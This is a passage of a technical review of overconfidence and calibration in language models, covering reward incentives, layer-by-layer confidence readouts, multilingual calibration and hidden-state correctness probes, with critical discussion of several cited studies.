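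Reinforcement learning seems to affect models differently. According to the paper, nearly all modern language models go through it as the last stage of training. If that includes GLM-4 9B, one of the five models tested, its ECE of below 0.04 on three of the four classification tasks is surprising. Gemma 3 4B's ECE ranged from 0.154 to 0.357 on the same three tasks. GLM-4 was much worse when it judged its own written answers, with ECEs between 0.137 and 0.315. The objective alone can't explain such differences between models and tasks. The strength of the penalty, the length of training and the choice of rewarded tasks may all contribute, and they vary together in these comparisons.

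### Rewards for confidence, guessing and calibration

In RLHF the reward comes from a second model that imitates human judgments, so it does not necessarily track correctness. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report that Leng and colleagues (2025) found that reward models used in PPO often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are right. Under the formula for the penalised optimum, if confident wording earns a bonus of 0.2 and β is 0.1, the share of confidently worded responses rises from 50% to 88%. This bias would most directly affect the confidence that a model expresses in words.

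According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that training teaches language models to give an answer, even an incorrect one, rather than recognise that they don't know. Grading that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know" creates this incentive. A guess that is right with probability *p* then has an expected score of *p*, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero.

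A penalty of *k* points for wrong answers changes the expected score to *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), so guessing pays only when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With a penalty of 1 the threshold is 0.5, and with a penalty of 3 it is 0.75. The guessing argument explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but it doesn't by itself explain overconfident probabilities, because a model could guess and still give its guess a probability of 0.3. The sharpening effect of the reward has to explain the overconfidence.

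Developers could also reward calibration directly. Suppose the model states a confidence *c* along with its answer, and the reward is 1 or 0 for correctness minus the squared error from the Brier score. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2$$

This is highest at *c* = *p*, where it equals *p*². In the first example, A would earn 0.36 and B 0.16, so the model should still choose A, the likelier answer, but state 60% instead of 100%.

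The logarithmic score is also proper, but adding it to the reward for correctness can remove the incentive to answer well. With an honest confidence of 0.6, answer A would have an expected reward of about −0.07, while a deliberately absurd answer with a stated confidence of zero would receive 0.

Neither version calibrates the token probabilities of the answer. Expected reward is still highest when the model always chooses A, so the optimal model gives A a probability of 1 and then states, also with probability 1, that it is 60% sure. The same training run can therefore produce a calibrated statement in words and an overconfident output distribution.

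## Confidence read out layer by layer

Training objectives can explain why probabilities become too high, but not where in the network this happens. Three studies examined that question more directly by reading out confidence layer by layer in public models, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Joshi and colleagues found that late layers reduce overconfidence, while Huang and colleagues found that it appears only there. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the last layers improve calibration in English and worsen it in most other languages.

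### What a plain readout can get wrong

Training fits the output head to the last hidden state. Earlier hidden states differ from that one in length and in the directions they use, and both differences can distort a readout from an earlier layer.

Length matters because of the normalisation. Let $r_\ell$ be the root mean square of the hidden state's entries after layer ℓ, and let $\Delta_\ell$ be the sum of everything that later layers add. With the gain folded into the unembedding matrix, a head with RMSNorm gives

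$$z_t = \frac{r_\ell}{r_L}\, z_t^{(\ell)} + \frac{w_t \cdot \Delta_\ell}{r_L}$$

The final logit contains the readout from layer ℓ, scaled by the ratio of the hidden state's length at layer ℓ to its length at the last layer. Hidden states usually grow with depth, so this ratio is usually below 1. Suppose the length doubles between layer 28 and the last layer, and the readout at layer 28 has a logit margin of 4 between two options. The readout's confidence is then 0.98. If the later layers add nothing that separates the two options, the final margin is 2 and the final confidence is 0.88. Layer 28 therefore looks overconfident, although the network never outputs the 0.98.

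The readout can also understate confidence at a middle layer. The layer may represent "the answer is A" along a direction that the unembedding matrix barely responds to, which the next few layers convert into one it does respond to. The readout at the middle layer would then be nearly uniform even though the hidden state already determines the answer.

A third problem is that confidence on multiple-choice questions depends on whether the probabilities are rescaled over the answer letters. At a middle layer, the four letters may hold very little of the total probability. If they hold 0.01 together and A holds 0.006, the confidence in A is 0.006 over the whole vocabulary but 0.6 after rescaling. If these values are typical of the layer and its accuracy is 50%, it is badly underconfident without rescaling and mildly overconfident with it. At the last layer, this choice usually matters much less.

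Belrose and colleagues (2023) propose a remedy for the first two problems in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. For each layer they train a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ that translate the hidden state before the head reads it:

$$z^{(\ell)} = W_U\, n(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training minimises the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the translated readout, without using the correct answers. If the translation cannot distinguish cases where the final probability of A is 0.95 from equally common cases where it is 0.05, the KL divergence is lowest when the readout gives 0.5 for both. A well-fitted tuned lens therefore can't be much more confident, on average, than the final layer is about the same tokens, at least on text like its training text. It would remove excess confidence that came only from the shorter hidden state.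 It would also inherit any overconfidence of the final layer, so it can't be an independent standard of calibration.

All three studies used the plain readout rather than the tuned lens, although Huang and colleagues cite the tuned lens paper for their method. Joshi and colleagues apply the final normalisation at every layer. Huang and colleagues include it in their main text but omit it from a formula in an appendix, and Zhou and colleagues write their formula without it. If they also left it out of the computation, a middle layer's confidence would depend directly on the length of the hidden state. If they applied it only at the last layer, that layer would be on a different scale from the others.

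### The correction phase

Joshi and colleagues tested four models with about 32 layers each, including Microsoft's small Phi-2 model. The models answered MMLU questions with a letter, without seeing any solved examples. The researchers report the layers at which the accuracy and ECE curves change direction, counting from zero.

| Model | Accuracy starts to rise | Accuracy levels off | ECE rises | ECE falls |
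|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 22 | 25–26 | 26–28 | 29–31 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 | 17 | 25–28 | 28–31 |
| Mistral-7B | 16–17 | 24 | 24–28 | 28–31 |
| Llama-2-7B | 24 | 27 | 25–27 | 28–31 |

In Phi-2, accuracy stays near 25%, the level expected from guessing, through the first two thirds of the network and then climbs within a few layers. ECE peaks around layer 28, after accuracy has levelled off, and falls again before the output. Joshi and colleagues call this fall a confidence correction phase.

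The peak comes at a very similar point in all four models, even though their answers settle at very different depths. In Llama-3-8B, accuracy plateaus eight layers before ECE begins to climb, so high confidence doesn't follow automatically from having an answer. In Llama-2-7B, the two stages overlap, so part of the change in ECE could come from the change in accuracy.

ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so the curves alone can't show that the models were overconfident at the peak. The paper's reliability diagrams for Phi-2 on the science and mathematics questions do show confidence above accuracy, with a gap that widens and then narrows. For the other three models, the paper gives only ECE curves and a related measure, the largest gap in any bin. It also defines confidence over the whole vocabulary in one place and over the option letters in another, so it is not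 entirely clear which definition the results use.

The pattern is clear only on MMLU. Joshi and colleagues also tested sentence acceptability, everyday causal reasoning, film reviews and a two-option version of TruthfulQA. On these tasks Phi-2's accuracy kept improving until about layer 28, so there is no range of layers where confidence changes while accuracy stays flat. Calibration on the film reviews improved steadily, without a sharp correction, and on TruthfulQA the probabilities were often too low, especially in the earlier layers. Llama-3-8B performed too poorly on most of these tasks to be informative, but its late correction reappeared on the causal questions, where its accuracy did improve.

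Joshi and colleagues interpret the fall in ECE as active regulation, but the readout isn't enough to show this. In the example with a margin of 4, confidence drops from 0.98 to 0.88 because the hidden state gets longer, without any component that responds to uncertainty. Training may still have made the model depend on that growth, since it fits the head's scale to the length and content of the final hidden state. Testing whether late layers lower confidence selectively, where the answer is doubtful, requires a comparison between questions or an intervention. Joshi and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that lowered Phi-2's ECE when they added it, but the same method failed in the other models.

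In Phi-2, the final output is better calibrated than the readout three layers earlier. This correction phase weighs against the idea that confidence only grows with depth and becomes excessive in the last layers.

### Late margins in confident answers

Huang and colleagues looked at factual questions instead, at the position where the answer begins. They selected answers with a final confidence of at least 0.95 and followed the logit margin back through the layers. For each post-trained model they took 500 correct answers and 500 errors, choosing errors that recurred under repeated sampling. The base versions made so few confident errors that the researchers used all of them.

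Through layer 26 of 32 in Mistral-7B, the average margin stayed at or below 0.3 and the entropy stayed above 2 nats. The margin then rose above 4 within three layers. Huang and colleagues conclude that overconfidence emerges only in the late layers, after about 85% of the model's depth.

Selecting answers for high final confidence accounts for much of this. If a token has a probability of 0.95, the runner-up has at most 0.05, and the margin is at least log 19, or 2.9. Answers selected this way must therefore end with large margins, apart from small differences between the confidence of the first token and that of the whole answer. The readout adds the timing, which was the same for correct answers and errors, and also the same in the base model. Under this readout, the late surge appears in confident answers whether they are right or wrong, so it can't be a mark of overconfidence.

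The paper also records when the final token first takes the lead and keeps it until the end. The table gives the average layer.

| Model | Layers | Correct answers | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 32 | 27.19 | 27.94 |
| Mistral-7B, post-trained | 32 | 27.26 | 28.36 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 36 | 31.59 | 32.12 |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 36 | 35.35 | 35.34 |

Post-training hardly moved this point in Mistral-7B, but in Qwen3-8B it moved to the last layer or the one before. This could mean that the post-trained model settles on an answer later, but it could equally mean that its hidden states become readable by the output head only at the very end. A plain readout can't distinguish between the two. The description "strictly late" is also too strong, because correct answers in base Mistral-7B settle at 85.0% of the depth on average, so some must settle earlier than that unless they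 all settle at the same point.

Wrong answers settled about one layer later than correct ones in post-trained Mistral-7B, but no later in post-trained Qwen3-8B. The growth of the margin from layers 8–16 to layers 24–32 distinguished correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 in Mistral-7B and 0.59 in Qwen3-8B. Final confidence did better in both models. The path through the layers therefore differs slightly between correct and wrong answers, although the paper describes it as identical, and its shape is only a weak predictor of errors.

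Another result in the appendix fits poorly with the claim that the difference arises late. Huang and colleagues report that at layer 16, halfway through the network, the readout's entropy was 2.72 standard deviations lower in the post-trained models than in the base models. They suggest that post-training narrows the distribution in the middle of the network and that the last two to four layers then amplify this narrowing. If so, the search for the cause should begin well before the output head. But one version received a chat template and the other received solved examples, and the appendix formula lacks the normalisation. Either of these could produce a large difference in entropy at a middle layer.

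Huang and colleagues also describe the correct token as suppressed. Among confident errors in post-trained Mistral-7B, the first token of the correct answer ranked highest in only 3.8% of cases, compared with 94.4% among confident correct answers. This contrast follows almost by definition, because an error usually begins with a different token. The correct token's median rank is more informative. It was 6 on the common facts in TriviaQA and 42 on the more obscure ones in PopQA. These ranks don't show that late layers pushed the token down, since the correct token for an obscure fact may never have been near the top.

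### Does overconfidence rise late or get corrected late?

In Mistral-7B, which both studies examined, the two findings cover overlapping layers rather than successive stretches in which confidence rises too far and then comes back down. Joshi and colleagues found that ECE rises between layers 24 and 28 and falls between layers 28 and 31. The margins that Huang and colleagues measured begin to grow after layer 26 and pass 4 within the next three layers, so their growth spans the ECE peak at layer 28.

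The two studies differ more in which answers they follow than in which layers. Joshi and colleagues average over every question, while Huang and colleagues keep only answers that end above 0.95, which excludes any answer whose confidence rose past that level and then fell back. Suppose 40 wrong answers have a confidence of 0.95 or more at layer 28, and 25 of them fall to 0.7 by the last layer. The ECE curve would show a correction, but Huang and colleagues' sample would include only the other 15, whose margins rise and stay high. Both descriptions would be accurate for the same network.

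They also use different tasks. On multiple-choice questions with four options, the models answer with a letter, and their accuracy levels off as early as layer 17. On factual questions, the names in the answer appear in the readout only around layer 27, which may leave too few layers for a separate correction to show.

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) divides the network into four stages, ending with one called residual sharpening. Suppression neurons, which lower the scores of particular groups of tokens, become common towards the end of the network. They raise confidence when they suppress competing tokens and reduce it when they suppress the top token. The entropy of the readout sometimes rises again at the very end, which is consistent with the last layers reducing confidence. This makes it more plausible that the correction phase is a general tendency,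 though higher entropy improves calibration only when the earlier distribution was too sharp.

Neither study establishes what post-training does to the correction. A post-trained model's confidence might peak higher or fall less afterwards, and either change would produce the same overconfident output. Telling them apart would take calibration curves for a base model and its post-trained version, measured on the same questions with the same plain prompt. Huang and colleagues have matched pairs of models, but their curves cover only confident answers. Joshi and colleagues don't compare a model before and after post-training, though they do cover all answers.

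The output head's weights are the same at every layer of a readout, so a rise or fall in the curve between two layers must come from a change in the hidden state's direction or length. But the height of the whole curve depends on the head. Doubling the gain would double the margin at every layer without removing the rise or the correction. A late rise in confidence therefore doesn't show whether the head's scale is right or too large.

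### Calibration in other languages

Zhou and colleagues tested models from eight families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The questions came from MMMLU, a translation of MMLU into 14 languages, and from Belebele, a reading test in 122 language variants. Each prompt contained eight solved examples in the language of the question.

In all eight families, confidence separated right from wrong answers better in English than in the other languages. For LLaMA3, here the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC on MMMLU was 0.80 in English and averaged 0.64 in the other languages. ECE was also higher outside English in seven of the eight families. It was 0.046 in English and 0.231 in the other languages for LLaMA3, and 0.158 and 0.212 for Qwen2.5. The gap was smaller for Qwen3, at only 0.121 and 0.137, and its training data covered 119 languages, compared with 29 for Qwen2.5. Olmo3's ECE was about equally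 high in English and the other languages.

The ECE values need caution because some are impossible under the usual definition, which weights each bin by its number of answers. An ECE weighted this way can't exceed the square root of the Brier score. Mistral's Brier score in Bengali was 0.117, so its ECE should be at most 0.34, but the paper reports 0.497. Weighting all ten bins equally would explain the figure. Mistral answered only 0.1% of the Bengali questions correctly, so the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin is close to the confidence itself, and the midpoints of the ten bins average 0.5. If the MMMLU results use equal weights, a bin with three answers affects the ECE as much as a bin with 500.

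The gap between LLaMA3's mean confidence and its accuracy was much smaller than its ECE. On average, it was underconfident by about 0.025 in English and about 0.07 in other languages, where its mean confidence was 0.345 and its accuracy was 0.412. Poor calibration outside English is therefore not always overconfidence. Aya, which Cohere built for many languages, was overconfident both in English and in other languages, with a mean confidence of 0.77 and an accuracy of 0.49.

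Part of LLaMA3's underconfidence may come from the answer format. Its mean confidence was 0.240 in Japanese and 0.232 in Chinese. If the probabilities of the four answer letters added up to 1, the highest would be at least 0.25, so some of the probability must have gone to other tokens. When probability is spread over different ways of writing an answer, the measured confidence is low even if the model strongly favors that answer.

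### The best layer outside English

Unlike Joshi and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues record the probability that each earlier layer gives to the model's final answer. Suppose layer 20 gives B a probability of 0.9 and A 0.05, and the final answer is A, which is correct. Joshi and colleagues would count layer 20 as confidently wrong, while Zhou and colleagues would count it as underconfident about a correct answer. The curves from Zhou and colleagues therefore show how useful each layer is for judging the final answer, but not whether the layer is calibrated about its own prediction.

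By this measure, LLaMA3's calibration in English improved all the way to the last layer. In most other languages, calibration was best in the late-intermediate layers, from layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA3 and from layer 26 of 32 in Aya, and then got worse. At layer 29, ECE was more than 13 points lower than at the last layer in German and more than 16 points lower in Hindi. Zhou and colleagues report the same pattern in all eight families and in the 80-layer, 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The paper shows an English curve only for LLaMA3, so the evidence for the contrast with English is narrower than the evidence for the pattern in the other languages.

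The English result also differs from Joshi and colleagues' Llama-3-8B curve, where ECE rose until layer 28. The two results don't necessarily contradict each other. If early layers give little probability to the final answer, confidence starts far below accuracy and rises toward it, so temporary overconfidence in other answers never appears. The studies also used different versions of the model and different prompts.

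The MMMLU values for ECE are doubtful, so the other measures are a useful check. Zhou and colleagues chose the layer with the lowest average ECE on one set of questions and tested it on another. The table compares that layer with the last layer, averaged over languages.

| Model and questions | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3, MMMLU | 0.224 → 0.143 | 0.230 → 0.228 | 0.641 → 0.714 |
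| LLaMA3, Belebele | 0.177 → 0.137 | 0.204 → 0.183 | 0.690 → 0.713 |
| Aya, MMMLU | 0.244 → 0.176 | 0.305 → 0.271 | 0.683 → 0.667 |
| Aya, Belebele | 0.157 → 0.154 | 0.191 → 0.201 | 0.729 → 0.668 |

For LLaMA3 on MMMLU, ECE fell by more than a third while the Brier score barely changed. The ranking of answers improved, which suggests the earlier layer had some information about correctness that the final probability obscured. In Aya, the ranking got worse on both question sets. Its earlier layer was less overconfident on MMMLU but also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

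Zhou and colleagues extended the test to MGSM, a set of school math problems in several languages, which LLaMA3 solved step by step. One of their measures of confidence was the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens, averaged over the response. The fourth column is the sum of the second and third.

| Language | Accuracy | ECE, last layer | Sum | Layer with lowest ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
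| English | 0.64 | 0.180 | 0.82 | 29 |
| German | 0.55 | 0.262 | 0.81 | 29 |
| Spanish | 0.55 | 0.267 | 0.82 | 29 |
| Russian | 0.53 | 0.303 | 0.83 | 30 |
| Japanese | 0.45 | 0.369 | 0.82 | 28 |
| French | 0.41 | 0.425 | 0.84 | 27 |
| Thai | 0.41 | 0.427 | 0.84 | 27 |
| Bengali | 0.18 | 0.660 | 0.84 | 23 |

If LLaMA3 was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence is the sum of its accuracy and its ECE. Its confidence was then nearly the same in every language, between 0.81 and 0.84, and the languages differ in ECE because they differ in accuracy. LLaMA3's underconfidence outside English on multiple-choice letters therefore doesn't extend to written solutions.

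The last column would be explained if confidence rises with depth at about the same pace in every language. Confidence would then pass Bengali's accuracy of 0.18 early and English's accuracy of 0.64 late, and the layer with the lowest ECE would be roughly the one where confidence matches accuracy. The order of the languages fits this well, with Russian one layer out of place. Even English did better at layer 29 than at the last layer by this measure. When the geometric mean of the token probabilities was used as the confidence, the last layer was best for English, layer 30 for Bengali and layer 31 for the other six, so the language with the lowest accuracy again had the earliest best layer.

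A low ECE at layer 23 therefore doesn't mean that layer 23 contains a better estimate of whether a Bengali solution is right, because a layer that gave every solution a confidence of 0.18 would also have a very low ECE.

### The account of representational drift

Zhou and colleagues attribute their multilingual results to a change in what successive layers represent. According to earlier work that they cite, including *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler and colleagues, 2024), the middle layers bring inputs in different languages into a largely shared space, which often resembles English in models trained mainly on English. Later layers adapt this shared content to the word order, grammar and vocabulary of the language in which the text continues. On this account, the hidden state gradually represents less of the answer's meaning and more of the next token. Zhou and colleagues propose that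 the final layer, after training mostly on English, makes this adaptation in a way that keeps confidence useful for English but distorts it for other languages.

The account makes most sense for underconfidence. Suppose a model is 80% sure of a meaning but splits that probability equally between two ways of writing it. The first token of each gets 0.4, although the answer is right 80% of the time. A layer that still represented the shared meaning could give a better estimate. LLaMA3's missing probability in Japanese and Chinese and the rise in AUROC when Zhou and colleagues took its confidence from an earlier layer both fit this account.

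Spreading probability over several wordings explains overconfidence less well, because it lowers the confidence in each wording. Something else must have made Aya's final probabilities too high, and LLaMA3's in the mathematics problems. Aya's AUROC also fell at the earlier layer, but if this explanation were right, the signal should have been clearer there.

The multiple-choice task is a weak test of the idea. The answer to a question is the same letter in Hindi or German as in English, so the late layers have little to translate. Zhou and colleagues also did not measure how much of the hidden state the languages share at each layer and relate that to calibration. They infer the link because the best layers lie in about the region where other studies found shared representations. But if confidence rises with depth, an overconfident model's best layers would fall in the same region.

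They suggest that English-centred post-training is responsible, and point out that the models with the most English-centred training have the largest gaps between languages. But those models also saw less text in other languages before post-training. On Belebele, languages with more web text had better Brier scores (rank correlation −0.59), which a shortage of training text could explain without any change in the last layers. Layer curves for the base version of LLaMA3 in the same languages would help separate the two explanations, since an effect of post-training should be absent there.

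In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) found a different case in which the last layers do worse than earlier ones. They gave models classification tasks with solved examples in the prompt, labelled correctly in some prompts and falsely in others. The readouts from early layers were similar for both kinds of prompt but diverged beyond a certain depth. After false examples, accuracy declined through the remaining layers, so stopping at an earlier layer gave better answers. The researchers traced part of the decline to attention heads in late layers that copy the false labels from the examples.

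The study measured errors in the choice of answer, not calibration, but its results are consistent with the idea that late layers adjust the output to fit the text at hand. After a series of false labels, the text is reasonably likely to continue with another, so a model that gives a false label high probability may be well calibrated about the text while being confidently wrong about the task.

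## What trained probes find in the late layers

Layer readouts show only what the output head responds to. Researchers can instead train a classifier, called a probe, to predict from a hidden state whether an answer is correct. If the probe separates right from wrong answers better than the output probability does, the hidden state contains information about correctness that the output probability leaves out.

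### How a correctness probe works

Researchers collect answers, mark each one right or wrong, and store the hidden state *h* at a chosen layer and token position. The model's weights stay fixed. The most common probe is logistic regression:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid h) = \sigma(u \cdot h + b)$$

Training fits the vector *u* and the offset *b* to the labels by minimizing cross-entropy. The rows of the output head are instead trained to predict the next token, so a direction that tracks correctness may hardly affect the differences between the leading logits.

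Suppose a model answers two-option questions, always with a logit margin of 3 and therefore a confidence of 0.95. One entry of its hidden state is 0 for familiar subjects, where the model is right 98% of the time, and 1 for obscure subjects, where it is right 60% of the time. If the head gives this entry the same weight for both options, the entry has no effect on the confidence. With equal numbers of familiar and obscure questions, the model's confidence has an AUROC of 0.5 for separating right answers from wrong ones, while a probe that reads the entry reaches 0.79. An earlier layer would have to shrink the margin on obscure subjects for the output to reflect the difference.

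Probe studies need two controls. The hidden state of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 entries, and some studies fit probes to a few hundred answers, so a probe can easily memorise its training questions. Researchers have to test it on questions with no answers in the training set. They also have to measure the AUROC of the output probability on the same answers, since a probe with an AUROC of 0.8 adds little if the output probability also reaches 0.8.

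A low ECE is weaker evidence than a high AUROC, because training fits the probe directly to correctness labels with a proper loss. In an extreme case from *Unsure but Certain* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026), the best-calibrated score in the main comparison, with an ECE of 0.012, came from a probe that detects typing errors in the question. Its AUROC for answer correctness was only 0.533.

### The depth at which correctness is easiest to read

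Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained correctness probes on 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They used the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, each with correct and incorrect answers. They supplied these answers to the models, rather than having the models write their own, and took the hidden state at the last token. They kept all answers to a question together in either the training set or the test set.

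The table shows the best layer for seven of the models, counting from zero.

| Model | Number of layers | Best layer | Depth | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 12 | 11 | 100% | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 35 | 100% | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 12 | 46% | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 16 | 53% | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 28 | 20 | 75% | 0.94 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 23 | 75% | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 32 | 69% | 0.95 |

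In all three GPT-2 models, probes predicted correctness best at the last layer. In the eight larger models, they did best at a layer between 46% and 75% of the way through the network. Size may not explain the difference, because the GPT-2 models are base models and the larger ones are all instruction-tuned.

Mistral-7B is the clearest case of late layers that don't help the probe. The probe performs best at layer 23. After that, the hidden states begin to vary in more independent ways, and their estimated dimension grows from 25 at layer 25 to more than 80 in the last few layers, but the probe doesn't improve. Cho and colleagues suggest that the model expands its representation to prepare for the unembedding matrix. The timing fits this idea, but they did not test it by intervening on those layers.

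This result has limited implications for overconfidence because the hidden state comes from the last token of a finished answer. At that position, the network predicts what follows, such as a full stop or a new line. Whether the answer was true may matter little for that prediction, so the late layers can drop this information without making any answer probability worse. The probability of the answer itself comes from earlier positions, where the late layers have to distinguish between possible answers. Knowing which layer gives the best probe also doesn't show how much information is lost in later layers, since a probe at the last layer could be almost as accurate.

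In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) report a related pattern, in which middle layers gave better results than the last layer on 32 text-embedding tasks. These tasks use hidden states as summaries of a text, for example to group articles by topic or find sentences with similar meanings. They don't measure the model's confidence or whether its own answers are correct, so a last layer that does poorly on them could still produce well-calibrated probabilities for the next token.

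### Where probes beat the output, and where they tie

Cho and colleagues found a simple difference between the hidden states of correct and incorrect answers. A classifier that averages the hidden states of each group and assigns a new answer to the nearer average performed within 0.02 AUROC of a trained probe. It worked best when the hidden state was first reduced to between two and eight dimensions. In GPT-2, 25 labelled answers were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.69, about 90% of the value obtained with all the data. The results therefore can't be explained by elaborate probes memorising quirks of the training set.

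On TruthfulQA, the probes did much better than the output measures. For Qwen2-7B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.64 for P(True) and 0.58 for semantic entropy. (Another comparison in the same paper gives P(True) as 0.48 for this model and question set.) Semantic entropy was at a disadvantage because it depends only on the question. If the researchers computed it from answers sampled for each question, it would be the same for the right and wrong answers, and with one of each per question, its AUROC would be 0.5 regardless of what information the model had. P(True) is a fairer comparison because it can differ between the two answers.

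On ordinary questions, the distance to the averages had no advantage over P(True). For Qwen2-7B, the distance scored 0.91 to 0.97 on two sets of science and common-sense questions and on FEVER, a fact-checking set, while P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95. In this model, the output therefore contains nearly all the information about correctness that a simple classifier can find, except on questions about popular misconceptions.

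Misconceptions are a special case because people often repeat them in text, so a high probability for one can be an accurate prediction of what comes next. The hidden state may still distinguish the misconception from the facts, and a probe trained on truth labels can detect the difference. In that case, the probe and the output disagree because one was trained to predict truth and the other to predict text, not because the last layers damaged the information.

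A probe can also learn features specific to one question set. Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA alone for each of eight models, and the probes' average AUROC on the three ordinary sets ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. Probes that had found a general signal of correctness should have transferred better. They may have learned partly how TruthfulQA phrases a denial of a popular belief, although the researchers ruled out answer length as an explanation. Training on several question sets and testing on another raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models, but hardly improved it for the three GPT-2 models.

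### Internal accuracy and stated confidence

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) compares two kinds of probe. One predicts how often a model will answer a question correctly over 50 samples. The other predicts the percentage the model will state when asked how confident it is. Both use the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything.

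In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variance on held-out questions, and the stated-confidence probe explained up to 85%. The two probe vectors were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. Two random vectors of the same size (3,584 entries) typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, positive or negative. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model encodes its likely accuracy but does not use it when stating a confidence.

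The cosine alone doesn't establish this. The correlation between the predictions of two linear probes *u* and *v* is

$$\rho = \frac{u^\top \Sigma\, v}{\sqrt{(u^\top \Sigma\, u)(v^\top \Sigma\, v)}}$$

where Σ is the covariance of the hidden states. If two entries of the hidden state have the same variance and a correlation of 0.9, a probe that reads only the first and a probe that reads only the second have a cosine of zero, yet their predictions have a correlation of 0.9. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions instead of single ones. The average angle was 76 to 80 degrees, depending on the layer, about the same as the 79 degrees expected for random sets. Angles of this kind also leave out the covariance. In addition, the hidden states for the two original probes came from different prompts, one that asked for a solution and one that asked only for a rating, which could by itself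 change the directions.

A second method gave different results. The researchers subtracted the average hidden state of low-confidence cases from that of high-confidence cases, and did the same for accuracy. This difference in averages reflects how the hidden state varies with confidence or accuracy, while a regression probe also adjusts for correlations among the hidden state's entries. When the model only rated its confidence, the confidence and accuracy directions had a cosine of up to 0.26, so they were partly aligned. When the prompt asked for a rating and a solution together, the cosine fell as low as −0.63.

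Miao and Ungar's printed prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and they took the hidden states before the model generated any text, so the model had not yet reasoned about the problem. The reversal, which they call a "reasoning contamination effect", may therefore reflect the wording of the prompt or preparation for the solution rather than interference from reasoning.

A model's hidden states can predict its accuracy fairly well even when its stated confidence matches that accuracy poorly. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) found this in Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which a company had post-trained from Qwen3-8B with rewards for correct forecasts of future events. Their probes combined hidden states from all the tokens of the model's reasoning. Some took a plain average, some took a weighted average with learned weights, and others measured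 how pairs of features varied together across the text. The probes had a much lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the model's stated confidence.

The result also held for GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, where Sarfati and colleagues trained each probe on 11,835 responses and tested it on 2,960 others. Written reasoning may contain the answer or a probability, which a probe could pick up from the text. The researchers therefore also examined only the responses that contained neither, which left 423 for GLM-4.7-Flash and 1,747 for GLM-4.5-Air.

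They also removed news articles from the prompts to test whether the probe's output would change with the forecast. In 23% of the cases where the removal strongly affected the forecast, the written reasoning did not change accordingly. The size of the change in the forecast had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the change in the probe's output, but only 0.22 with the change in the reasoning. This makes it less likely that the probe merely summarises what the model has written.

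These forecasting results concern the confidence that the model states in its text, so they don't show that the token probability of the answer lacks the same information. The probe's lower ECE is also to be expected, because the probe learned from thousands of forecasts with known outcomes, while the model's stated confidence received no such adjustment.

### A model with near-certain errors

Yadav and colleagues compared a hidden-state probe with the model's confidence in its answer, which was almost always close to 1. They tested LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which starts with a fully masked answer and fills in the positions over several steps, usually beginning with those where it is most confident. They swapped letters in GSM8K problems to imitate typing errors and measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities, each recorded when the model filled in that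 position.

The typing errors lowered accuracy from 56.0% to 37.3%, but average confidence only fell from 0.988 to 0.982. Nearly all the wrong answers had a confidence of at least 0.95. The share was 100% (232 of 232) in one analysis of 400 altered problems and 99.2% in the main results, where the accuracy implies about 251 errors. The two sets of figures probably come from different runs.

The comparison model was LLaMA-3-8B. Like the other models discussed so far, it is autoregressive, meaning it writes one token after another. The researchers fitted each probe to 200 problems and tested it on 400 others.

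| Altered GSM8K problems | LLaDA-8B | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.2% | 31.5% |
| Errors with confidence above 0.95 | 99.2% | 2.2% |
| ECE of output confidence | 0.610 | 0.576 |
| AUROC of output confidence | 0.575 | 0.628 |
| AUROC of hidden-state probe | 0.665 | 0.721 |

The share of errors with confidence above 0.95 greatly exaggerates how much the models differ. LLaMA-3-8B's wrong answers had an average confidence of 0.887, just below that threshold, and its ECE was nearly as high as LLaDA's. Its output confidence separated right from wrong answers somewhat better than LLaDA's did, but the difference of 0.053 in AUROC was within the margin of error.

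The probe improved AUROC by about 0.09 in both models, so the diffusion model's extreme confidence did not come with an unusually large amount of unused information. The probe still scored LLaDA's wrong answers above its right ones in about a third of comparisons. Training on both clean and altered problems raised LLaDA's AUROC to 0.720, but a probe that used only the question already reached 0.647, so much of the signal concerned the question's difficulty.

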